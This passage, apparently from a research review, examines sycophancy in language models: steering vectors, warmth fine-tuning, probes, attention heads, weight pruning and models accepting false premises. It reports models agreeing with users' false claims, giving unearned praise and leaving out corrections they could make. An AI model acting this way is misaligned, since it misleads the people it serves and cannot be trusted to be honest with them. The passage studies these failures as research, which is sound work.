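### Directions for roles and traits

Steering changes a model's character without describing that character in the prompt. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) compared existing vectors for general roles, such as Skeptic and Peacekeeper, with a vector built specifically for sycophancy from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers. Each role vector is a model's activations in that role minus its activations as the default assistant.

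The test had 300 questions in which a user gives a philosophical opinion and the model chooses between two answers. Each question appeared with the answers in both orders because Gemma 2 27B had a 93% bias towards option A. Steering towards Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge reduced the preference for the user's answer in both Gemma and Qwen 3 32B. The average reduction was 68% of the purpose-built vector's in Gemma and 98% in Qwen.

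Steering Gemma towards the conciliatory roles Peacekeeper, Pacifist and Collaborator barely increased its agreement with the user. If steering could turn agreeableness up as well as down, agreement should have risen more. Qwen was a weaker test because it already agreed with the user 84% of the time, and strong steering towards Pacifist made it repeat itself.

The role vectors were also nearly perpendicular to the purpose-built one, with cosine similarities between −0.17 and 0.17 (1 means the same direction, 0 perpendicular and −1 opposite). In Gemma, the similarities for the three critical roles were zero or slightly positive. Because the purpose-built vector points towards sycophancy, any part these roles share with it should have increased agreement. The reduction in Gemma must therefore come from other parts of the role vectors, although the two kinds of vector may still affect the same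 process in later layers.

The 98% figure for Qwen is less convincing than it looks, because random vectors of the same strength also made Qwen less sycophantic on average. The vectors for the critical roles reduced sycophancy by only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations more than the random average. In Gemma, where random vectors had very little effect, the margin was 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations.

A different possibility is that sycophancy is a mixture of traits. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025), in *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, proposed several recipes, one of which is:

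*v*<sub>sycophancy</sub> ≈ *v*<sub>flexibility</sub> + *v*<sub>sentimentality</sub> − *v*<sub>inquisitiveness</sub>

Each *v* is a direction for one trait. A model steered this way should adapt to the user's view, respond to the user's feelings and become less likely to check the claim. Other combinations use different traits. Strategic flattery, for example, includes confidence and immodesty. On this account, even sycophancy has several causes, and there is no particular reason to expect false-premise acceptance or jailbreaks to share them.

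The evidence so far is preliminary. Jain and colleagues built directions for sycophancy and six broad traits in four models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. The sycophancy direction was closest to extraversion. It also overlapped with honesty-humility, which is odd because people who score low on that trait are the ones who flatter others. Jain and colleagues suggest that modesty may explain the overlap. Tone could also explain both results, since sycophantic text is often enthusiastic, like extraverted text, and self-deprecating, like modest text. The study includes no steering results, so it isn't yet clear whether adding these traits together makes a model sycophantic.

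### Training a model to be warm

The best evidence on this comes from retraining models. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in a warmer tone while keeping their content. They trained five models, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations and compared each with its original version.

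The warm models made more mistakes even when the user expressed no opinion. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points after controlling for model and task, and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness.

To check whether retraining itself caused the drop in performance, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better. Asking for warmth in the system prompt produced smaller and less consistent drops in performance than training for it.

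When the user stated a false belief, the warm models had an error rate 11 percentage points higher than the originals. But this figure includes mistakes the warm models would have made without the false belief. A better measure of sycophantic agreement is how much accuracy each model loses when the user adds a false belief to the same question. The table gives this loss in percentage points, calculated from the accuracies in the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025).

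| Model | Original | Warm | Original, sad user | Warm, sad user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 4.0 | 9.0 | 4.7 | 6.8 |
| Mistral Small | 7.4 | 5.6 | 7.2 | 11.9 |
| Qwen 32B | 3.8 | 7.3 | 4.8 | 11.5 |
| Llama 70B | 6.7 | 6.4 | 6.6 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o | 2.4 | 5.1 | 1.5 | 6.2 |
| Average | 4.9 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 8.3 |

On average, warmth training increased the effect of the user's belief by about 2 points, or 3 points if the user was sad. The warm models had fewer right answers to lose, so it is fairer to express the loss as a share of those answers. That share rose from 6% to 9%, and from 6% to 12% with a sad user. Warmth training therefore increased sycophantic agreement, but most of the additional errors had nothing to do with the user's opinion. In Llama 70B, warmth training did not increase the effect of the user's belief.

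All the added beliefs were false, so the test can't show whether the warm models also agreed more with users who were right.

#### Refusal in the same models

The warm models and the original models refused harmful requests at similar rates on AdvBench. If one disposition controlled all three failures, the training that made models more sycophantic should also have made them refuse fewer of these requests. The similar rates are the most direct evidence against a single disposition in any of these experiments, but there are two reasons to treat this evidence with caution.

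Ibrahim and colleagues deliberately kept refusals in the training data so that the models wouldn't learn to stop refusing. They sampled equally from six kinds of conversation, including refusals. The models therefore practised refusing in a warm tone, which could have kept refusal steady even if warmth would otherwise have weakened it.

The other is that AdvBench mostly consists of blunt requests for obviously harmful help. A small shift in a model's threshold for refusing would affect borderline requests long before these. Such a shift may show up in the preprint's counts of refusals on ordinary questions. After warmth training, Llama 70B's refusals on medical questions fell from 633 to 50 out of 14,000 answers, and Llama 8B's fell from 708 to 56. The cold version of Llama 70B refused 710 times, so retraining alone doesn't explain the drop.

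However, refusals on the same questions rose in Mistral Small (from 60 to 91) and Qwen 32B (from 32 to 64). The counts come from a search for typical refusal phrases, and a warm model may word its refusals differently. A better test would leave refusals out of the training data and use a balanced set of disguised requests.

Ibrahim and colleagues didn't test false-premise acceptance separately, but some of their questions involve it. One is about how to stay safe from an acquaintance who might be a witch. The warm GPT-4o's answer was to gather information and perhaps have a candid conversation with the person. A single answer is only an illustration, but it suggests that the study's existing data could be sorted to measure false-premise acceptance.

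### Separating positive emotion from compliance

Warmth might increase sycophancy because it comes with a desire for approval. Researchers tested this idea by steering Qwen 2.5 32B and Gemma 3 27B. They generated 600 short stories for each of 21 emotions and related states, then averaged each model's activations over each set of stories to get a direction for that state. They combined the directions for happy, loving and proud into a positive-emotion direction *p*, and those for approval-seeking, validation-seeking and people-pleasing into a compliance direction *c*.

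The two directions overlapped heavily, with a reported similarity of 0.74 in Qwen and 0.72 in Gemma. To separate them, the researchers removed from *c* everything that lay along *p*:

*c*′ = *c* − (*c*·*p*)*p*

Here *p* and *c* have length 1, so *c*·*p* is their cosine similarity. The remainder *c*′ is perpendicular to *p*, and the researchers rescaled it to length 1 before steering. They also removed *c* from *p*.

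The test had 100 prompts, covering delusions, bad business ideas, faulty code, pseudoscience and similar claims. Without steering, Qwen gave sycophantic answers about 20% of the time and Gemma about 17%. Steering along the full compliance direction raised these rates to about 80% and 62%. Steering along positive emotion with compliance removed also raised them. But steering along the compliance remainder lowered sycophancy in both models, while the tone of the answers stayed warm.

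This counts against the simple idea that approval-seeking explains why warm models are sycophantic. It also suggests that a model can sound warm without being sycophantic. The reduction may not mean much, though, because Qwen's rate ended at about 18%, compared with 20% without steering, and a 2-point difference on 100 prompts could easily be chance. Kelkar and colleagues' random vectors also reduced agreement in a Qwen model, so small reductions should be compared with those from random vectors.

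The geometry makes a reduction fairly likely as well. Suppose that the effects of steering add up in a straight line, that *p* increases sycophancy by *a* and *c* increases it by *b*, and that their similarity is 0.74. The effect of the remainder is then:

(*b* − 0.74*a*) / 0.67

This is negative whenever *b* is less than 0.74*a*, so the compliance direction could increase sycophancy a good deal and still leave a remainder that reduces it. The two remainders also point in largely opposite directions (similarity −0.74), so if one increases sycophancy, the other will tend to reduce it. The two results are therefore closer to one finding than to two independent ones.

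The directions come from stories about people who seek approval, so they may capture how the model represents the concept of approval-seeking. Something different could make a model go along with its own user, even if both have the same name.

### Is agreeableness a cause or a description?

Saying that a model agreed because it is agreeable explains very little if researchers measured agreeableness partly by whether the model agrees. The character studies have this problem, since accommodating characters are supposed to accommodate people. To show that agreeableness is a cause, researchers would need to change it without asking the model to agree, then find that the failures change as predicted.

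Warmth training comes closest, because the rewritten replies were meant to keep the same content. But GPT-4o, which did the rewriting, was also told to validate the user's feelings, and a model trained on those replies might extend that habit from feelings to beliefs. If so, the cause is a fairly specific habit of validation. Warmth training also increased errors when the user stated no belief, which a tendency to agree with the user doesn't explain.

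The other evidence doesn't point to one underlying trait either. Conciliatory roles didn't reliably increase agreement, the sycophancy direction was closest to extraversion, and careless characters gave in too. "Agreeable" therefore seems to describe how some models behave reasonably well, but it doesn't yet seem to refer to an internal trait that causes the behavior.

These experiments also concentrate on one of the three failures, as the table shows.

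| Work | Agreement with users | False-premise acceptance | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Opinions only | Not measured | Not measured |
| Fitz and colleagues | Giving up an answer when challenged | Not measured separately | Hazardous knowledge and moral judgement, but not refusal |
| Kelkar and colleagues | Philosophical opinions, plus 16 factual claims | Not measured | Not measured |
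| Ibrahim and colleagues | False beliefs about factual questions | Not measured separately | Refusal of blunt requests |
| Emotion and compliance steering | False or dubious claims | Not measured separately | Not measured |

Only the warmth study measured both sycophantic agreement and refusal in the same altered models, and it didn't include a balanced test of either.

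## How sycophantic agreement arises inside a model

Besides changing a model's character and recording how its answers changed, researchers have looked for the cause of sycophancy in the activations and weights that produce each answer. If one compliance disposition drives all three failures, sycophancy at least should have a single cause. In many models, agreement with a stated opinion seems to have a fairly compact mechanism. But the same mechanism appears to handle claims from textbooks and experts, and sycophantic praise seems to work differently.

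### An early case for a single cause

In *Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation steering*, Panickssery (2023) built a steering vector from pairs of sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers to opinion questions and added it to Llama 2 7B Chat. The steered model said that eating dessert for every meal was a great idea. It also became less accurate on TruthfulQA, where the user normally states no opinion, and claimed that a tortoise is generally faster than a hare. Claude 2 and GPT-4 scored the answers to 200 questions for truthfulness, and the scores fell as the vector got stronger.

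Panickssery took this as a sign of a "concentrated decision point" between pleasing the user and describing reality. Damage to the model alone doesn't seem to explain the drop in truthfulness, since it should have lowered accuracy whether the vector was added or subtracted.

But the vector may have captured something broader than a choice about honesty. The steered answers were often gushing, and a gushing character might be careless with facts. Subtracting the vector also caused occasional errors, because it made the model more disagreeable. Opinion questions have no right answer, so a vector built from them can't distinguish deferring to a mistaken user from agreeing in general.

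### Agreeing with true and false claims

Vennemeyer and colleagues separated the two by having users make both true and false claims about sums and simple facts. For example, a user claims that 18 − 12 is 5, or that it is 6. The response either agrees or disagrees, which gives four combinations. Agreeing with a true claim is *genuine agreement*. The researchers also added praise, such as "You are brilliant", to some responses.

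Each behaviour has a direction at each layer of Qwen3 30B, calculated by comparing the responses that showed the behaviour with all the others. In layers 2–10, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. They began to diverge around layer 10 and were nearly unrelated by layer 25, where their similarity was about 0.07. From layer 30, the similarity partly recovered. The praise direction's similarity to both was below 0.2 throughout.

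Steering seemed to confirm the split. Adding the sycophantic-agreement vector raised sycophantic agreement by 16.6 percentage points, averaged over layers, while the largest effect on another behaviour averaged 1.0 point. Subtracting the genuine-agreement vector lowered genuine agreement by 8.7 points, and adding the praise vector raised praise by 9.3 points, each with a side effect of 0.4 points.

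The evidence for treating praise separately is good. Sycophantic agreement started near 0%, so it could easily have risen with praise, but it hardly moved. The separation was less clean in Llama 3.1 8B, where the praise vector raised praise by 38.8 points and changed another behaviour by 7.9.

The case for two kinds of agreement is weaker, because a single agreement variable would produce the same steering results. Vennemeyer and colleagues steered sycophantic agreement only upwards and genuine agreement only downwards. Increasing a general tendency to agree would raise only sycophantic agreement, since the unsteered model already accepted nearly every true claim. Reducing it would lower only genuine agreement, since sycophantic agreement was already near zero.

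They also ran a harder test that partly avoids this problem, using TruthfulQA questions without checking what the model knew. Before steering, 49.8% of answers agreed with misinformation from the user and 6.2% agreed with a true claim. The sycophantic-agreement vector changed its target 4.5 times as much as anything else, and the genuine-agreement vector changed its target 2.9 times as much. These results are better evidence of some separation between the behaviors.

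On SYCON, the benchmark of multi-turn conversations, the sycophantic-agreement vector made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 for the genuine-agreement vector. But the two vectors increased the number of times the model changed its position by similar amounts, 0.14 and 0.10.

### What the diverging directions could mean

The change in cosine similarity also has a simpler explanation. Suppose that a layer represents agreement along a direction *a*, and the truth of the user's claim along a perpendicular direction *t*. Relative to the overall average, the activations for the four combinations are then:

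- genuine agreement: *a* + *t*
- sycophantic agreement: *a* − *t*
- disagreeing with a true claim: −*a* + *t*
- disagreeing with a false claim: −*a* − *t*

If the four are equally common, comparing sycophantic agreement with the average of the other three gives a direction proportional to *a* − *t*. The same calculation for genuine agreement gives *a* + *t*. The cosine similarity between these two directions is:

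(|*a*|² − |*t*|²) / (|*a*|² + |*t*|²)

This has the same form as the correlation between forward and reverse items on a balanced questionnaire. In the early layers, the model has not yet computed whether the claim is true, so *t* is close to zero and the similarity is close to 1. The similarity falls to 0.07 once *t* is 93% as long as *a*. So the directions could diverge as they did without any change in how the model represents agreement.

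This account also predicts selective steering. Adding *a* − *t* pushes the model both to agree and to treat the claim as false. If treating the claim as false makes the model more likely to say false things, both pushes favor agreement when the user is wrong, but they cancel out when the user is right.

These calculations show that the geometry can't rule out a single agreement mechanism, but not that there is one. The finding that still holds is that, by the middle layers, the model's activations differ depending on whether it is agreeing with something true or something false. So sycophantic agreement isn't just a failure to register the error.

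### Separate representations, one steering direction

In June 2026, Buchan published a test of whether steering against sycophancy also reduces agreement with true statements. The test used the two-sided topics on which a user argued each position to Llama 3 8B. Buchan averaged the model's layer 8 activations separately before it agreed and before it disagreed, then used the difference between the two averages to steer it towards disagreement.

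On topics where the model had agreed with both sides, agreement started at 93% and fell by 89%. Agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, started at 96% and fell by 14%. In other analyses in the paper, agreement with true statements fell by 20% or more.

Yet the model represented the two kinds of agreement differently. Buchan compared the main directions in which activations varied within each kind, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. The similarity was 0.15, compared with 0.32 for random splits of the same data.

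Steering could still affect both kinds of agreement even if they are distinct inside the model. Suppose that sycophantic agreement runs east on a map and factual agreement runs north. A direction calculated from an equal mixture of the two points north-east, with a cosine similarity of 0.71 to each, so moving along it changes both. Buchan's steering direction overlapped about equally with the two kinds of agreement because the labels recorded only whether the model agreed. To change one without the other, researchers would need labels that also distinguish true claims from false ones, as in Vennemeyer and colleagues' grid.

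Buchan describes this as a gap between what researchers can read from activations and what they can change through them. The gap may exist only for this kind of intervention, and Buchan suggests that intervening on individual attention heads could close it. The drop in agreement might also come partly from overlap with the refusal direction.

It is less clear why the same push reduced one kind of agreement so much more than the other. Buchan argues that the difference can't come from how far each rate had to fall, since both started above 90%. But a model can favor agreeing much more strongly in one case than in another even when both rates are near 100%. If it agrees in 20 out of 20 trials, its odds of agreeing might be 50 to 1 or a million to 1, and a moderate push would noticeably lower the rate only at 50 to 1. A single agreement signal could therefore explain the result if the model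 favored one kind of agreement more strongly than the other.

Other results in the paper fit this explanation. The rate of sycophantic agreement was 93% with a prompt that asked the model to act as a friend in a casual conversation, but 5% with a neutral prompt, which suggests that the model's opinions on those topics weren't firm. Factual agreement was also vulnerable under the neutral prompt, where steering at half strength cut agreement with true statements from 100% to 70%.

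### Facts, opinions and motives

Other studies divide sycophancy by subject matter. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared giving in on a fact with giving in on an opinion. In their conversations, the user makes a false claim or states a strong opinion, the assistant corrects the claim or stays neutral, and the user pushes back. The researchers trained probes on one kind of conversation to recognise replies that gave in, then tested them on both kinds. The table gives the results on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

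| Probe trained on | Probe tested on | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Facts | Opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinions | Opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinions | Facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |

In Gemma, the probes for sycophancy about facts and about opinions each worked almost as well on the other kind, and the two steering vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.84. In Llama, the probes transferred poorly and the similarity was −0.11. Steering Llama with the vector for the same kind of sycophancy changed how often it gave in by 22 points on facts and 59 on opinions, while the vector for the other kind changed it by 11 and 19. So the two kinds of sycophancy may be a single disposition in some models but not in others.

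Some of Llama's split could come from the data. Its vector for facts was weak even on facts, and Baez and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets of conversations probably differ in irrelevant ways. They also took the activations at the end of the reply, after the model had given in or held firm. A probe at that point could be detecting the words of a concession, such as an apology, rather than what caused it.

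Using separate vectors controlled Llama's sycophancy better than using a combined one. At best, the combined vector reduced sycophancy to 11% on facts and 14% on opinions, while adjusting the two vectors separately reduced it to 9% and 7%. Two adjustable settings should do at least as well as one, so the small gain on facts means little, but the larger gain on opinions is more convincing.

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, divided sycophancy by motive. They gave Gemma 2 9B descriptions of characters who agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict, and put each character in the same 948 situations. The test also included a neutral assistant and one told to avoid sycophancy. An automated judge that saw only the replies picked the correct character from the five 57.8% of the time, but it identified the conflict-avoiding character only 18.7% of the time,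 about as often as it would by guessing. But probes of the model's activations separated the three motives perfectly from layer 14 onwards.

The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because the descriptions were in the prompt. A probe could probably also distinguish a model told to agree formally from one told to agree casually. In another test, Jain and colleagues removed the descriptions and used only situations designed to bring out each motive. The probes still scored 96.7%, but the situations also differed, and the researchers accept that the probes may have picked up regularities in the text.

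Interventions by Jain and colleagues suggest that warmth, approval-seeking and conflict avoidance share much of their mechanism. The three motives had a common main direction and used mostly the same attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. When the researchers disabled 96 heads in turn, 26 mattered more for warmth than for the other two motives, and none mattered specifically for approval-seeking or conflict avoidance. Removing the directions associated with a motive had less than 7% of the effect on the output that removing the whole layer had. The paper's abstract refers to "distinct attention circuitry", but these results support that claim only weakly for warmth and not at all for the other two.

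### Why probes can't settle the question

If a probe can separate two behaviours, the activations contain some information that distinguishes them. That information might be the content of the prompt or the truth of a claim, so the same mechanism could still produce both behaviours.

Researchers could also make the opposite mistake and infer two mechanisms where there is only one. Shapira and colleagues, who proposed that sycophantic agreement comes from in-context updating, trained a probe on answers to users who simply suggested a wrong option. The probe was 99.5% accurate when the suggestions were reworded, but only 51.8% accurate when the user argued for the wrong answer. That drop looks like evidence of a different mechanism.

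However, the probe still ranked the second set of answers fairly well, scoring 0.75 where 0.5 is chance. It misclassified them because its cut-off was in the wrong place. When the researchers disabled weights they had chosen using simpler kinds of pressure, Llama 3.1 8B gave in to users who gave arguments 55% of the time, down from 90%. The same weights therefore helped to produce behaviour that the probe couldn't classify.

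An intervention is stronger evidence, as long as each behaviour can become either more or less frequent and random changes of the same size have less effect.

### How a user's opinion reaches the answer

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on multiple-choice questions and found that the models agreed with a user's wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average. To see where in the model this happened, they applied the final output step to earlier layers, which shows the answer the model would give if it stopped there. In Llama 3.1 8B, the user's answer became dominant around layer 19 of 32.

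Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, found that the opinion has an effect several layers before that. They used three versions of each question:

- The plain version has no opinion, and the model answers correctly.
- The opinion version adds a sentence such as "I believe the answer is (B)", and the model switches to B.
- The relabelled version has no opinion, but swaps the letters of two options so that B is now correct.

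The model answers B in both altered versions, but only the opinion version contains pressure. The researchers saved activations from the plain version and pasted them into the others, one layer at a time. In the relabelled version, this began to restore the original answer only at layer 17, where the model selects an answer. In the opinion version, it began to do so around layer 12. The opinion had therefore changed the activations before the model selected its answer.

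Chen and colleagues traced this early signal to a small set of attention heads. On questions where Llama's answers were always sycophantic, replacing the output of four heads with their output from the plain version of each question reduced sycophantic agreement from 100% to 13.5%. Disabling single heads raised accuracy under pressure by up to 44 points and lowered accuracy on plain questions by at most 6.

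Most of these heads also carried opinions in other formats. The model wrote free answers in one, the user objected in a second turn and proposed another answer in another, and the user referred to hydrogen only as the lightest and most abundant element in a third. In each case, eight of the ten most important heads were the same as before. The heads therefore don't simply copy a word or a letter.

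When the user only asked "Are you sure?", the overlap fell to four in ten heads. Some of the other heads seem to suppress the model's first answer. Interventions provide evidence that these heads matter, but their role is inferred from probes that recovered the right answer from their output. Llama therefore appears to have at least two partly different mechanisms for giving in, one that brings in a suggested answer and another that weakens the original.

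#### Before preference training

Seven of the ten most important early heads were also among the top ten in the version of Llama trained only to predict text. Later training more than doubled their effect but didn't create them. For this comparison, Chen and colleagues replaced "I believe the answer is (B)" with "The answer is (B)", because a model without assistant training may not treat "I" as the user. The heads may therefore respond to any asserted answer, whoever asserts it.

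*Don't Blame The Preferences* also suggests that sycophancy arises early in training. It tested three open models after each training stage. After training on example conversations, the stage before preference training, each model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. At least for these models, this is evidence against the view of most experts in Ye and colleagues' survey that preference training is the main cause of sycophancy.

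### One matrix in ten models out of eleven

*Belief Without Justification* (Noël, 2026) makes the strongest claim for a compact cause. Besides attention heads, each layer contains a block that processes each token separately by multiplying its activations by large tables of weights, called matrices. Any matrix can be broken down into patterns, ranked by strength, that each turn one input direction into one output direction.

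Noël weakened the strongest patterns in a single matrix. This reduced sycophancy by 31 to 77 percentage points in ten of eleven open models, which ranged from 1 to 14 billion parameters. Strengthening the same patterns raised sycophancy by 18 points on otherwise neutral inputs. The result held across several model families, so one developer's training is unlikely to explain it.

Mistral 7B was the exception, as Noël had predicted from the structure of its weights. Chen and colleagues also found that the opinion signal was spread over more heads in Mistral 7B than in Llama, and Buchan's steering had little effect on a Mistral 7B model. Sycophancy in Mistral 7B may therefore have no compact source.

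One matrix can control a behaviour without being its only cause. It could receive several signals from earlier layers, as the hypothesis that separate mechanisms converge in late layers predicts. The strongest patterns in a matrix may also affect many other behaviours. If weakening them also makes the model reject true claims or ignore good corrections, the matrix controls something broader than deference to mistaken users.

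### Taking the context as evidence

Shapira and colleagues tested for this in October 2026 with their experiment on 1,000 weights. They estimated the effect of setting each weight *w* to zero as:

−*w* × ∂ℓ/∂*w*

Here ℓ is the model's loss on a sycophantic answer, which is higher when the answer is less likely. A large positive score means removing the weight should make the answer less likely. The researchers protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, then removed the highest-scoring weights among the rest. The rate at which Llama gave in to users fell from 57.4% to 37.5%. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size from the same matrices left the rate at 57.4%.

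Pruning also made the models less responsive to reliable sources. The table shows how much the influence of each kind of claim fell, calculated from the paper's log-odds measurements. Log-odds show changes in a model's confidence even when its final answer stays the same.

| Claim added to the question | Llama, from the user | Llama, from a reliable source | Qwen, from the user | Qwen, from a reliable source |
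|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asserts the right answer | 50% | 53% | 30% | 25% |
| Asserts a wrong answer | 35% | 40% | 42% | 36% |
| Doubts a wrong answer | 17% | 15% | 35% | 34% |
| Doubts the right answer | 11% | 13% | 39% | 41% |

In every row, pruning reduced the influence of the user and the reliable source by similar amounts. If the pruned weights had mainly made the model please the user, the user's claims should have lost much more influence than the source's. In Llama, pruning reduced useful corrections more than it reduced the influence of wrong answers. Doubts lost much less influence than assertions in Llama, while Qwen showed no such difference. The difference in Llama fits Chen and colleagues' finding that "Are you sure?" works through different heads in that model.

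The pruned models still made some use of the prompt. Shapira and colleagues gave them examples of film reviews and news articles sorted under made-up labels, and asked them to label new ones. Llama's accuracy went from 90% to 88% on the reviews and from 42% to 43% on the articles. The models had specifically lost a readiness to change an answer because someone had made a claim about it.

If models weigh claims as evidence, as this account holds, they should agree more with experts. But Wang and colleagues had earlier found that the user's stated expertise changed the rate of agreement by no more than 4.4 points in any model. They tested what users said about themselves, whereas Shapira and colleagues described outside sources as reliable, and models may give more weight to descriptions of outside sources. The added influence of a reliable source also varies by model. Before pruning, such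 a source moved Qwen towards a wrong answer about 50% further than a user did, but moved Llama only 16% further.

A claim has some extra influence on a model when it comes from the user. Wang and colleagues found that "I believe" produced more agreement than "They believe". Shapira and colleagues found that models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from an unnamed third party. A disposition to please the user could explain that difference, but so could training on conversations in which the user's statements are usually relevant and often true.

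The tendency Shapira and colleagues found is broader than sycophantic agreement, since it includes sensible deference to a textbook, but it doesn't seem to extend to praise. Llama gave overly positive feedback on users' work 49.4% of the time before pruning and 49.9% after.

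## Why models accept false premises they could correct

A model that accepts a false premise isn't necessarily going along with the user. To correct the request for a caption about Marie Curie discovering penicillin, the model has to know who discovered penicillin, notice that the request assumes otherwise, and choose to say so. The chance of a correction is the product of three probabilities:

P(correct) = P(know) × P(notice, if it knows) × P(say so, if it notices)

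Suppose one model succeeds at these steps 90%, 60% and 90% of the time, and another 90%, 95% and 57% of the time. Both correct about 49% of false premises. The first model's failures come mostly from not noticing that the premise is false, while the second usually fails because it notices but doesn't correct the premise, and only this second kind of failure fits a compliance disposition.

Noticing a false premise is the hardest step to measure. Asking a model directly whether Curie discovered penicillin tests its knowledge, but it also singles out the claim, so the answer doesn't show whether the model would have noticed the error on its own.

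### Routine instructions that suppress corrections

In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen and colleagues used errors that models usually catch. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 300 requests, each with a false premise. One asked for the key features of Tesla's Model S when it launched in 2008, though the car launched in 2012. Eight models corrected the false premise in 80–99% of the requests when given no further context.

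The researchers then added a background ("I'm writing a literature review"), a format such as LaTeX, and an instruction to stick to the task. DeepSeek V3.2 corrected the Tesla date in the plain request, but with these additions it wrote a formal paragraph about the car's debut in 2008. The plain request didn't ask about the date either, so the additions must have caused the failure.

In the paper's main results, models accepted in context between 19% (Qwen3.5-Plus) and 90% (GPT-5.1) of the premises they had corrected. These figures overstate how often a typical prompt fails, because each premise appeared in up to ten versions and counted as accepted if the model failed on any of them. A model that failed on a random fifth of prompts would fail at least once on 89% of premises after ten attempts. The table gives the percentage of requests in which a model accepted the premise without hedging,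 with each premise shown once per condition.

| Model | Plain request | With background | With instruction to stick to the task | With all additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3.3 | 8.0 | 28.7 | 60.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.3 | 0.3 | 14.3 | 58.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 5.0 | 3.7 | 14.4 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 12.0 | 30.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 4.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 4.0 |

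The effect is still large in four of the six models. Telling the model who the user was and why they were asking made little difference on its own. An instruction to leave out anything extra had a larger effect, which depended heavily on the wording. In another test, four models accepted 10–26% of premises with no such instruction and 55–97% when the prompt told them to state everything as fact without caveats.

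Lack of space doesn't seem to explain why models accept false premises they could correct. Gemini accepted 29% of false premises with a 50-word limit and 40% with a 3,000-word limit, but only 15% with no limit.

These failures fit a compliance disposition in the sense that the model does what the user asked. But the model is following an instruction about what to write, and may not be deferring to the user's belief. A user who asks for no disclaimers has given the model a reason to leave out a correction, so some of these cases are ordinary instruction-following with a bad result.

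### Does the model still register the error?

To support their claim that the models still register the error, Chen and colleagues studied 134 premises that Qwen3.5-9B corrected in the plain request but accepted in context. They measured how improbable the words of each false claim were under the model's predictions, and how uncertain those predictions were at that point. These measures correlated at 0.96 and 0.90 between the two versions, so the model's predictions made the claim about equally unlikely in both. Its activations on the claim were also nearly identical.

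This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the similarity would appear whether or not the model had detected the error. In models of this kind, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. In the paper's examples, the instructions about format and scope come after the false claim, so they couldn't have changed the model's surprise or activations at that claim. Unusual names and phrases also make text surprising, and the analysis has no matching true premises to show how much of the surprise came from the error.

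The information the model used to correct the claim in the plain version was probably still available in the longer version. To see whether the model used it there, Chen and colleagues measured attention to the claim from the last token of the prompt, where the answer begins. In layers 3–11, the claim received about 0.6 times as much attention in the longer version as in the plain one. In layers 19–27, it received 2 to 2.3 times as much. The activations that led to correcting and complying had separated by the middle layers, so the researchers conclude that attention returns to the claim only after the response has been determined.

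The late increase may not be real. To adjust for length, the researchers compared the attention the claim received with what an even spread over the prompt would give it. Doubling a prompt's length doubles this adjusted figure if the claim's share of attention stays the same. The additions more than double the length of the Tesla prompt, which could account for most of the increase. The early drop is more convincing because the adjustment would tend to hide a drop in longer prompts. However, a model that pays less attention to the claim while forming its response may be partly failing to notice the error, so the drop doesn't clearly place the failure at the third step.

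Steering gives better evidence that the models could have made the corrections. Adding a correction direction at layer 11 raised the correction rate on these 134 requests from 0% to 58.2%, counting partial corrections. An instruction to check facts raised it only to 20.5%. In a trial on 20 requests, the correction direction worked on ten and a random direction on two. But steering also cut the model's score on a general knowledge and reasoning test from 78% to 61%. The researchers didn't try it on true premises, so the steered model might object to those too.

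*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* suggests a different obstacle to correcting false premises. The Italian model Minerva-7B accepted a falsehood for 18 of 25 facts when the prompt presupposed it and asked about something else, but for only one to four facts when the prompt asserted the falsehood and then asked for the truth.

In 25 cases where the model gave a false answer, the true answer was still detectable in its activations. Removing the direction for the false word while the model generated its reply restored the right answer in 11 cases. Removing a random direction, or the direction for an unrelated word, never did. The false word therefore seems to have been crowding out the true one, which could happen without any tendency to please.

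The same study trained a probe that could tell true from false with 77% accuracy. Removing the probe's direction restored none of the right answers, so a model might not use information that a probe can detect.

### When models don't notice the premise

Wagner studied subtler errors in 1,000 forum questions from CREPE, half of which had false premises. The five models had 2 to 14 billion parameters and received no instructions about format or scope. In a smaller test with an ordinary prompt, Llama 3.1 8B explicitly contested none of 120 false premises.

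Asking the models directly whether a question was sound did little to help identify false premises. Qwen2.5-7B gave sound questions an average soundness score of 0.93 and false-premise questions 0.84. The table shows how well different signals separated the two kinds of question, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Signal | Range across the five models |
|---|---|
| The model's confidence in its answer | 0.49–0.58 |
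| Asking the model whether the premise is sound | 0.43–0.67 |
| A program that sees only which words the question contains | 0.59 |
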